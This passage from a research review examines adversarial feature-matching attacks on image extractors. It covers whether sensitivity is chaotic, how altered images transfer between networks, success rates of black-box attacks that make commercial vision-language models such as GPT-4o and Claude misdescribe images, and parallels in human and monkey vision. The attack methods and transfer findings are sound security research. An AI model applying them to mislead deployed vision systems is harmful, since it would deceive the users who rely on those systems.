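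Kent draws a different conclusion. He sees an "extremely strong" connection between neural networks and chaotic systems, and his ratio did predict how well classifiers held up under attack, with a correlation of −0.91 between sensitivity and accuracy. That makes it a useful measure of fragility. But he also acknowledges that the trained networks' sensitivity grew more like a logarithm than an exponential, and without exponential growth the main reason for calling the fragility chaotic is gone. (The two middle columns of the table differ in their images as well as their weights, so training may not account for the whole gap between them.)

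The size of these ratios and exponents depends on how Kent measures distance. If the photographs had the usual 224 by 224 pixels, a ratio of 781 in typical change per pixel value or class score would be only about 20 in straight-line distance, because the network turns 150,528 pixel values into 101 class scores. The exponent for ResNet-18 would drop from 0.37 to 0.17. The comparison between depths would not change.

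He also found that when he varied the size of the changes by a factor of a thousand, the scores moved roughly in proportion. This suggests that the system is very sensitive but regular.

Farid's work on language models suggests how a network can have sensitive layers without exponential growth. He found that training makes each layer of the Pythia models stretch small differences more, but also makes the directions that successive layers stretch less aligned. For example, two layers might each double differences in one direction and halve them in the perpendicular one. If both layers stretch the same direction, a difference along it grows fourfold, but if they stretch perpendicular directions, their effects cancel and no difference grows. Farid did not study image extractors, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

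### Random and deliberate changes

The experiments on depth all test the most sensitive direction or one found by a search, whereas the theory of random networks covers typical directions, since χ describes what happens to a random change. Testing whether a trained extractor is chaotic in this sense requires comparing random changes with deliberate ones of the same size.

*Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (Melis, Demontis and colleagues, 2017) made this comparison for the iCub, a humanoid robot that recognises household objects. Its vision system feeds 4,096 FC7 features from a network trained on ImageNet to a simple classifier. Melis and colleagues moved each training image a straight-line distance of 10, once in a random direction and once in a direction chosen to mislead the classifier. The random change shifted the features by 0.022 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002.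 The deliberate change shifted them by 2.386 on average, about 108 times as far, with a standard deviation of 0.386.

Melis and colleagues read this as a sign of "significant instability" in the features, and the features are unstable along the deliberate direction. But in a deep chaotic network, random noise would also push the features as far from the original's as those of an unrelated image. A deliberate change could do little more than that, so the two shifts would be nearly equal. Here they differ by a factor of 108, which rules out chaos strong enough for noise to have this full effect by FC7.

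A 108-fold gap between the effects of well-chosen and random differences does not rule out chaos at an early stage. Even in a chaotic system, a random difference starts with only a small component along the fastest-growing direction. For the iCub's images, which have 49,152 values, this component is typically 1/√49,152 of the whole, or about 1/222. A well-chosen difference starts with a larger component and stays larger until both reach their maximum size, so a chaotic system could produce a 108-fold gap after only a few steps. The gap closing over further steps would distinguish such a system.

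In practice, more layers do not seem to close the gap between the effects of typical and worst-case changes. For very small changes to a photograph, the gap was at least as wide in the trained encoders that Szymkowiak and colleagues tested as in the iCub's network, though several of the encoders are much deeper. The encoders differ in much more than depth, but they show no sign that the gap narrows in deeper networks.

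### Which definitions the evidence meets

Trained extractors are chaotic if chaos just means that some tiny changes to an image have large effects on its features. This definition is very weak, since a fixed matrix with one large singular value also meets it. Requiring a positive finite-time Lyapunov exponent is hardly stricter. Many trained networks have one for at least some images, but so can a linear system, and the exponent's sign can depend on the units used to measure images and features.

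Trained networks do not appear to meet the stricter definition, which requires small differences to grow exponentially with depth. Random networks in the chaotic phase do meet it until the differences reach their maximum size. In experiments by Kent and by Storm and colleagues, the total sensitivity of trained networks levelled off with depth. Evidence on typical changes also suggests that trained networks do not meet the definition, since random noise affects the features far less than a deliberate change of the same size.

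Mixing is the definition closest to what Chaturvedi and Garain observed, but whether networks meet it depends on the version. In the better copying experiments, a small region around a photograph contains images whose features come close to those of many different targets. This resembles topological mixing over a single run of the network, if the allowed change to the photograph is large enough. Statistical mixing would require a typical point in the region to end up anywhere in feature space, but adding random noise to the photograph usually leaves its features near where they started. Classification also works against mixing. Kuehn and Wöhrer suggest thinking of it as an "unmixing process", because a successful classifier separates classes of images that are tangled together in pixel space.

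## Whether a copy made for one network works on another

In most copying experiments so far, researchers tested each matched image on the same network they had used to make it. Testing it on a second network helps show whether an extractor's most sensitive directions are accidents of its own weights. If they are, the second network should produce about the same features for the matched image as for the source photograph with a little noise added. If the image misleads both networks in the same way, they must have something in common.

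Random linear maps show what to expect from two extractors that have nothing in common. With m features and n pixel values, a perfect copy on one of them has to reproduce only about m/n of the squared difference between source and target. The other extractor is just as sensitive to the part left in place, so its distance ratio is about

√(1 − m/n)

For an extractor the size of CaffeNet up to FC7, with 4,096 features and 154,587 pixel values, this is 0.99. An image that perfectly copied the target's features on one network would then copy almost nothing of the target's features on the other.

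### Early copies failed elsewhere

Chaturvedi and Garain gave the 1,000 food photographs they had altered for Show and Tell to the other captioner, Show Attend and Tell. It wrote only 15 different captions for them, all of which suited the original photograph. When Show and Tell was given the images altered for Show Attend and Tell, it wrote 82 different captions, but only 32 of the 1,000 images got one that didn't suit the food. Images from the task-specific attacks did no better. Show Attend and Tell wrote just 11 different captions for those made with Show-and-Fool, all of which suited the original.

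This is good evidence that the features did not transfer. If the altered photographs had matched the targets' features on the second extractor, its captions would have described zebras and surfers.

Resizing may explain some of the failure. Inception-v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels and VGG16 takes 224 by 224, so the altered photographs had to be resized before they could be tested on the other captioner. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which can weaken a finely tuned pattern.

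An attack can become less effective even when only the extractor's weights change. Both captioners use fine-tuned extractors, and Chaturvedi and Garain's attack succeeded less often when it used the weights from before fine-tuning. N2NMN, the question-answering system, uses its extractor's published weights, so this mismatch doesn't arise.

Sabour and colleagues had found a stronger effect in 2015. They used each of several classifiers to make matched images from 100 pairs of photographs, then tested the images on the other classifiers. On average, the other classifiers got 54% of the images wrong, but they usually didn't choose the target's class. Part of the 54% may be ordinary error, since AlexNet's first guess is wrong for about four in ten unaltered ILSVRC photographs, but the matched images did seem to cause some additional errors.

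### How a label can transfer without the features

Early on, Goodfellow and colleagues thought that label attacks transfer because a harmful change lines up with a network's weights, and networks trained for the same task learn similar weights. According to *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), later work found that this alignment does not hold for networks trained on ImageNet.

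Two networks can also behave identically without having similar features. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, describe a simple case. One network computes features φ(x) and multiplies them by weights w to get its output. The other uses

features: Q⁻¹φ(x), weights: Qᵀw

where Q is any invertible matrix. The two matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every image, and any change to the pixels affects both outputs equally.

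A change δ added directly to the features may not transfer, because it shifts the first output by w·δ but the second by w·(Qδ). If Q is a random rotation and there are H features, the most harmful δ for the first network typically has only about √(2/(πH)) times as much effect on the second. For 2,048 features that is 1.8%, and the effect is as likely to help as to harm. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues similarly found that changes to the pixels transferred between ten ResNet-18 classifiers that differed only in their random seed, but changes to the internal features mostly did not.

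They conclude that attacks in "representation space" don't transfer unless the networks' features line up. Feature matching changes the pixels and uses the features only as its goal, so this conclusion doesn't cover it. In their two-network example, an exact copy would transfer perfectly, because if φ(x + d) = φ(t), multiplying both sides by Q⁻¹ shows that the second network's features match too. The failure with the captioners therefore suggests that no fixed matrix of this kind connects real extractors, at least for altered images, unless it greatly magnifies the small errors left in the copy.

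Matching the target's label on a second network requires much less agreement between the networks than matching its features. Suppose one extractor measures fur and stripes, another measures fur and background, and both classifiers use only the fur feature. An image that copies the target's fur and stripes gets the target's label from both classifiers, even if its background feature still matches the source's.

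### Aiming at other layers

In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019), Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues searched specifically for changes that would also work on another network. Like Sabour and colleagues, they moved a source image's features towards those of a single target image, but they tried layers throughout the network to see which worked best. They used only images that both networks had classified correctly, so ordinary mistakes can't inflate the results. The table gives results for the best layer, with pixel changes capped at about 18 levels.

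| Made on → tested on | Images | Misclassified | Given the target's class | Same, best label attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | CIFAR10 | 91.5% | 75.1% | 42.5% |
| VGG19 → ResNet-50 | CIFAR10 | 80.8% | 55.6% | 37.7% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 80.6% | 2.6% | 2.3% |

On CIFAR10, a wrong answer picked at random would be the target's class only 11% of the time, so a rate of 75.1% is far too high to come from disruption alone. Networks of quite different design must respond to some of the same changes. On ImageNet, the second network misclassified most of the altered images but assigned hardly any of them to the target's class.

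Inkawhich and colleagues attribute the difference to the layout of classes in feature space, which seems to vary more between the less accurate ImageNet networks. A simpler reason is that matching at that layer also usually failed to produce the target's label on DenseNet-121, the network used for the search. Of the images that got the target's class on DenseNet-121, 8.6% also got it on ResNet-50. Since only 2.6% of all the images got it on ResNet-50, at most about 30% can have got it on DenseNet-121.

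The layer that transferred best depended on the network used to make the images, not on the network they were tested on. For CIFAR10, it was late in DenseNet-121 and nearer the middle of VGG19. Both layers separated the ten classes well, but the layer that separated them best didn't always transfer best.

A year later, in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (2020), Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues stopped using single target images. They argued that attacks using such images scaled poorly to large networks, and that success depended too much on which image was chosen. Instead, they trained small classifiers to recognise a class from the features at several layers, and altered each photograph until these classifiers and the network's own output favoured the target class.

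When pixel changes were capped at 16 levels, DenseNet-121 classified images made on ResNet-50 as the target class in 57.9% of attempts, compared with 3.0% for a standard label attack. The highest success rate was 77.1%, for images made on one size of DenseNet and tested on another. The success rate on MobileNetV2, a small network with a different design, was below 25%. Each figure comes from 75,000 attempts, so chance explains almost none of these differences.

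Inkawhich and colleagues also trained similar small classifiers on the layers of the receiving network. The altered images raised the probability of the target class there too, in layers well before the output, so something in the features does transfer. But these classifiers measure how much an image's features resemble those of a class, and a class covers many pictures with very different features.

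The attack can also transfer between networks trained on different photographs. In another experiment, the two networks had 15 broad classes each, ten of them shared, but no training images in common. The attack succeeded in 63.1% of attempts, compared with 78.5% when both networks had trained on the same images. Quirks of particular training photographs therefore can't explain most of the transfer, but it could be explained by the faint predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe.

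### One encoder, many tasks

When several systems share an encoder, an altered image can affect all of them without having to transfer to another encoder. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, tested how far this goes with encoders such as DINOv2. They pushed a photograph's features as far as possible from their original direction, with no target image, so their experiments don't test copying.

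The changes were small, about 2.6 levels for a typical pixel value. With the smallest DINOv2 encoder, one version of the attack cut classification accuracy from 96.3% to 0.1%. The same images also cut the score for segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to which object, from 81.4 to 11.6. An attack designed for segmentation alone left classification accuracy at 40.6%. In a separate test on PaliGemma, disturbing the image encoder's features reduced the caption score from 131.4 to 16.4.

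Transfer between different encoders was much less reliable. It was somewhat more common between encoders of different sizes trained by the same method, but it still often failed, and Pulfer and colleagues found no clear pattern. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (2022) also found that the training method matters. Transformers trained with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, were most vulnerable to label attacks made on other DINO transformers. Transformers in general resisted images made on ResNet-50 better than images made on other transformers.

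Pulfer and colleagues then fine-tuned the encoders and tested them on images made with the original weights. DINOv2 classified 0.2% of these images correctly before fine-tuning. Its accuracy rose to only 10.4% after LoRA, which trains a few extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, but to 92.4% after full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. The images' effect thus depended heavily on the exact weights, which fits the lower success that Chaturvedi and Garain had with weights from before fine-tuning. This doesn't show that full fine-tuning makes an encoder robust, because a new search on the new weights might well succeed. Pulfer and colleagues also acknowledge that resizing or flipping an image weakens their attack, which makes resizing a more plausible reason for some of the captioners' failures.

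Other work has had more success between encoders, usually with an easier goal than copying. Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, used CLIP to make images that mislead detectors built on DINOv2. These detectors only decide whether a picture is of a familiar kind. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) reports disrupting image-caption matching on unseen models in 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the model used to make the examples. In that study, success from one model to another did not guarantee the same success in reverse.

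### Commercial models

Commercial vision-language models are a harder test because outsiders know neither their weights nor their training data. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) altered photographs to match a target on several open encoders at once, then asked GPT-4o and other commercial models of the time to describe the results. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) refined the method in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* and tried it on newer models.

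Both papers measure success in two ways. In the first, the commercial model describes the altered photograph and the target, and a language model scores how similar the descriptions are. A score above 0.3 counts as a success, which is fairly lenient. In the second, people list keywords for each target, such as "kid, eating, cake", and a language model checks how many of them the description of the altered photograph covers. The table shows results at a cap of 16 levels, mostly for 100 pairs of images.

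| Model | Similar description | Over half of keywords | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 54% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 78% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 | 29% | 18% | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 48% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 88% | 48% |

The first three rows come from the 2025 paper and the rest from the 2026 paper, which used a different method and a different judge. When Zhao and colleagues ran the older method on the newer models, it succeeded for 40% of images with GPT-6 Astra and 85% with Claude Sonnet 5.5, so newer models are evidently not always harder to mislead.

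The 2025 method's success rate on GPT-4o dropped from 95% with a cap of 16 levels to 82% at 8 and 26% at 4. Zhao and colleagues say that at a cap of 4, every method they tested was weak on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

Plain feature matching on one encoder almost never works here. AttackVLM, an older attack of this kind, succeeded on at most 2% of images against the three models from the 2025 paper, even at a cap of 16. Using several encoders helps a great deal, but the number of added features cannot explain why. Four encoders with 1,024 features each would have 4,096 in total, and by the estimate for unrelated linear maps, a perfect copy on all four would still leave a ratio of 0.99 on a fifth. The commercial models must therefore respond to some of the same changes as the open encoders.

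Copies that work on another network may do so because the changes contain faint traces of the target. Li, Zhao and colleagues noticed that the changes in failed attempts looked like uniform noise, while their own, more successful changes contained recognisable detail. At 16 levels there is room for a weak drawing of the target on top of the source, and any competent encoder might pick it up. Transfer of this kind would be evidence that encoders process images in similar ways, not necessarily that they share a fault.

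Striking examples are a poor guide to how often a copy made for one network works on another. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) includes an example in which GPT-4o describes an altered photograph of a monkey as a baseball player about to pitch. When Zhao and colleagues tried the same method on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, it succeeded for only 1% to 3% of images.

### Subjects transfer better than whole pictures

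The keyword scores suggest that a target's subject transfers much more often than its details. GPT-4o gave 95% of the altered images a description similar to the target's, but its description included every keyword for only 13%. The 13% figure probably understates the match, because even a good description of the unaltered target could miss a keyword.

Parts of the source image can also remain. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025) gives an example in which the target caption was about a dog lying on a bed with a pillow. GPT-4 described the altered photograph as a colourful mosaic bench with a red cushion, on which a small dog was curled up asleep. This description included the target's dog but not its bed, and it kept the source's bench, which a full copy of the target's features would have removed.

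A copy that matches the target's features more closely on one network does not necessarily work better on another. The clearest evidence is a comparison by Li, Zhao and colleagues, who matched whole source images to whole targets and also matched randomly chosen parts of the source. Matching whole images brought the features closest to the target's on the open encoders, but it had the lowest success rate on the commercial models. The search presumably achieved the extra similarity by exploiting sensitivities peculiar to the open encoders.

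Zhao and colleagues found a possible reason in the gradients. They compared a vision transformer's pixel gradients for two overlapping views of the same picture. Even when the views shared 60% of their area, the cosine similarity between the gradients in the shared region was below 0.1. Most of each search step therefore depends on exactly how the picture lines up with the encoder's grid of patches. Averaging over many views keeps more of what they have in common, and this improved transfer.

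These experiments show that labels, subjects and some class-related features can transfer between networks. Their success rates are not enough to show that a full feature vector can, because a model's output can match the target's subject while most of the altered image's features remain far from the target's. The direct test is to measure the distance ratio on the second network and compare it with the ratio for an unrelated photograph of the target's class. If the altered image came no closer to the target than that photograph did, only the class would have transferred.

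## Whether human vision is open to the same manipulation

The altered food photograph counts as a failure of the network only because people still see food in it. This treats human vision as the standard and assumes it is stable where the network's features are not. But researchers made nearly all of these images for a particular network, and such images often don't work even on a second network, so it is unsurprising that they don't work on people. A fairer test would use changes designed to affect human vision.

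Studies of people and monkeys mostly report the Euclidean length of a change, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this converts to

typical change in grey levels = 255 × length / √150,528 ≈ 0.66 × length

A length of 30 is about 20 levels. For comparison, *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) gives the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs as about 130, or 85 levels.

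### Changing what people report seeing

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo altered photographs using ResNet-50 classifiers, one with ordinary training and three with robust training. They showed each picture to people online for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose one of nine animal categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

Changes made with the ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. With the best of the robust networks, a change of length 30 led people to choose a category other than the original in about 90% of reports. When the change aimed at a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, while guessing would give about 11%. Blending in a photograph from the target category, within the same limit on length, had no such effect. The results were similar when people saw the pictures for between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds, so brief viewing doesn't explain them.

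One variant, which was close to feature matching, moved the picture's features in the robust network towards the average features of 60 photographs of a new kind of animal, rather than raising a class score. People again tended to report the target, though less often on average.

But a change of length 30 is large enough to add visible content. An object that covers 6% of a picture and differs from the background by 80 levels at every value makes a change of about that length. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, note that above a length of 20 one can fool people by pasting in an object. If the altered picture now shows parts of a bird, a person who reports a bird is not making much of a mistake. The result resembles what Engstrom and colleagues saw in robust networks,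 where matching a target's features made the picture look like the target, rather than a picture that has the features of a zebra but still looks like a plate of food.

The effect began at smaller sizes. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo estimate that people chose the target category more than 10% of the time once the length reached about 9 (about 6 grey levels).

### Slight biases from smaller changes

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues used caps of 2 to 16 levels and a more sensitive test. They made two versions of the same photograph, for instance an omelette, and altered one to make a group of classifiers label it a cat and the other to make them label it a truck. People looked at both for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck.

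When the alteration was capped at 2 levels, people's choices followed it 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The effect is tiny, but with hundreds of participants it is unlikely to be due to chance. The bias grew as the cap increased. Asking both questions about the same pair rules out the explanation that people just picked the less distorted picture.

This is consistent with the ordinary network's failure in the nine-category experiment, because a choice between two versions of one picture can reveal a bias far too weak to change what people say the picture shows. People made relatively few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single altered pictures, even at a cap of 16. Changes that work on several classifiers at once may also be less specific to any one of them.

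Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) re-examined earlier claims that people can guess how a network will label a fooling image in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* Agreement between people and networks fell to near chance when they controlled the choice of images and possible answers, and what remained seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. Veerabadran and colleagues' later design avoids some of these problems, but a person could still pick the more cat-like omelette because of a faint texture or edge, without seeing a cat in any sense.

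### Neurons in the monkey visual system

Category reports and choices show only the end result of visual processing. To measure something closer to features, Guo and colleagues recorded from a monkey's inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the pathway primates use to recognise objects. They loosely compare IT to the last layer before a classifier's scores.

They fitted a robust network to the responses at 21 recording sites, used it to design small changes to photographs, showed the monkey the results and refitted the network to the new responses. They repeated this over six days. For each site, they measured

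sensitivity = average over images of [ largest |r(x + d) − r(x)| found with ‖d‖ ≤ ε ] / σ

where r is the site's firing rate and σ is how much that rate normally varies from one photograph to another.

For image changes of length 1 to 10, the sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in robust networks. The search relied on an imperfect model of the brain, so the sites could be more sensitive than measured.

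A site that normally fired little for pictures of dogs would respond to them as strongly as to its preferred category after a change averaging only 4.0 in length (2.6 levels). At a length of 10, the altered pictures produced an average of 310 spikes per second, against 216 for the preferred category, although they usually didn't look like that category. In a pilot test for *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025), people could not detect changes of length 5.

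To explain why the world still looks stable, Guo and colleagues suggest that perception may be less robust than people think, or that some later process corrects the errors. Either way, driving one site is much easier than copying a whole set of features.

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, came closer to copying. They tried to push the activity of about ten IT sites at once in a chosen direction without otherwise changing it. The average shift was 2.7 standard deviations, compared with a normal range of about 4 for a site, and unwanted shifts were roughly 40% as large. In one experiment, they made the activity of six sites form the MIT logo, one column at a time. The altered pictures looked almost unchanged, though this is a judgment by eye.

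Ten responses are very few. By the earlier estimate for a random linear map, copying ten features takes a typical change of only

√(10 / 150,528) × 80 ≈ 0.65 levels

so almost any sensitive system should allow it. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues put IT at about 10 million neurons, whose activity probably varies in at least 1,000 independent ways. The same estimate for 1,000 features is 6.5 levels, and nobody has shown that the brain permits a copy on that scale. Their targets were also directions chosen by the experimenters and not the responses to another photograph.

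Robust networks are better guides to these neurons, as they are to people's reports. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust one. The two predicted responses to ordinary photographs about equally well. But when the researchers used them to design pictures meant to raise or lower a site's firing in steps, the intended and actual responses in one monkey correlated at 0.855 for the robust network and 0.470 for the ordinary one. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308.

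### Comparing the sizes and the attacks

The table sets some of these results beside feature matching in networks. The typical change can be smaller than the cap.

| Experiment | System | Change, in grey levels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues | CaffeNet | cap of 10 | 88% of the feature distance removed |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL | cap of 4 | target replaces source in 38.2% of pairs |
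| Chaturvedi and Garain | Show and Tell | typically 16.5 | target's exact caption in 56.9% of cases |
| Guo and colleagues | single sites in monkey IT | typically 2.6 | response reaches the level for the favourite category |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | people | cap of 2 | choice follows the change in 52% of trials |
| Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo | people | typically 20 | target category chosen in 60% of reports |

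Human perception seems more stable. Qwen3-VL often names the wrong main object when changes to the image are capped at 4 levels, whereas people rarely do so even at 16. The largest effect on people also needed a larger change than any of the network experiments in the table.

The comparison is unequal, though, because the searches on networks used each network's own gradients, while the changes shown to people were made using a stand-in for human vision. A network can also look very stable when it is tested on images altered for a different network, as Show Attend and Tell did with the food photographs altered for Show and Tell.

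A fairer comparison is between people and a network that the search did not use. Veerabadran and colleagues made this comparison with alterations capped at 2 levels, and the unseen network followed the alteration in 85.3% of trials, against 52% for people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found a smaller gap with robust networks. People typically needed about twice as large a change as a second network of the same design did. Both comparisons suggest a real difference between people and networks, but they probably exaggerate it, because a second classifier has more in common with the first than a person does.

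### Images that share a network's features

The comparison with human vision involves more than sensitivity, because a matched image also shares its features with a picture that looks nothing like it. Human vision has blind spots of this kind in at least one sense. As *MAME* (2025) recounts, different mixtures of wavelengths, called metamers, can look like exactly the same colour.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks. They started from random noise and adjusted it until its features at a chosen layer nearly equalled those of a photograph, with no limit on how much the noise could change. They kept an image only if its features matched the photograph's far more closely than the features of random pairs of photographs match each other, and if the network put it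 in the same category as the photograph. Then they asked people which of 16 categories each image belonged to. If the network ignored only what people ignore, people should still recognise the object.

People could recognize the images made to match a photograph's features in early layers, because these looked much like the photograph. Recognition then fell from layer to layer, and at the last layers of ordinary networks it was close to the 6% expected from guessing. Many of these last-layer images looked like noise. The pattern held for ten networks trained with labels, including some trained on much larger image collections, and for four trained without labels. Training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, didn't make the matched images easier to recognize.

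Robust training made metamers significantly more recognisable to people in all five networks that Feather and colleagues first tested, though people still recognised late-layer metamers less often than real photographs. Training on random changes of the same size did not help. But among 25 robust networks, those that resisted attacks better did not have significantly more recognisable metamers.

Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally resistant to label attacks, and both resisted feature matching better than the standard version. One avoids the distortions caused by shrinking feature maps, and the other begins with filters modelled on the primate visual system. People recognised the first network's metamers much more often than the second's. An extractor can therefore become harder to manipulate from a nearby photograph while its features still leave out things that matter to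 people.

How often other networks recognised a network's metamers correlated closely with how often people did. Much of what a network ignores must therefore be specific to that network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this, since images matched to several networks at once can be recognisable even when they are matched at late layers.

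Perhaps each person has their own blind spots too. Feather and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, because changes in training and structure reduced the problem in networks, so a recognition system need not have it to the same degree. This is a good argument that the problem isn't inevitable, but it doesn't show how severe the problem is in people.

Robust networks also still categorize images differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each put in different categories by two of four robust classifiers. Sixty people chose between the two categories, and each classifier agreed with them 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The average had to be near 50%, because every choice agreed with one classifier and contradicted the other, but no classifier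 matched people's choices notably better than the rest, even on pictures where all ten viewers agreed.

The better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers, which Reznik and colleagues had not used to make the pictures. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures test where categories begin and end rather than how easily features can be changed, because they were not small changes to photographs.

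### The search that nobody can run on a person

Nobody can run backpropagation through a brain to find out how each pixel value affects its responses, and measuring this by trial and error is impractical. Testing each of 150,528 pixel values separately, at one per second, would take almost 42 hours for one step of adjusting the image, and 500 steps would take almost two and a half years. Most of these changes would also be too small for a person to report any difference.

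Gupta and colleagues showed with nearly blank images that a search can work without gradients, but their search took 50,000 tries and needed an exact feature distance after each one. *MAME* proposes guiding a search for metamers with people's perceptual judgments, which are much coarser than these distances.

In the monkey experiments, Guo and colleagues found that changes of length 1 became 2.7 times as effective between the second and sixth days of recording, as their model of the neurons improved. The neurons had presumably been about as sensitive all along, so the earlier searches were missing more effective changes. The failure to find a small change that makes a person see zebras in a plate of food is therefore weak evidence that no such change exists.
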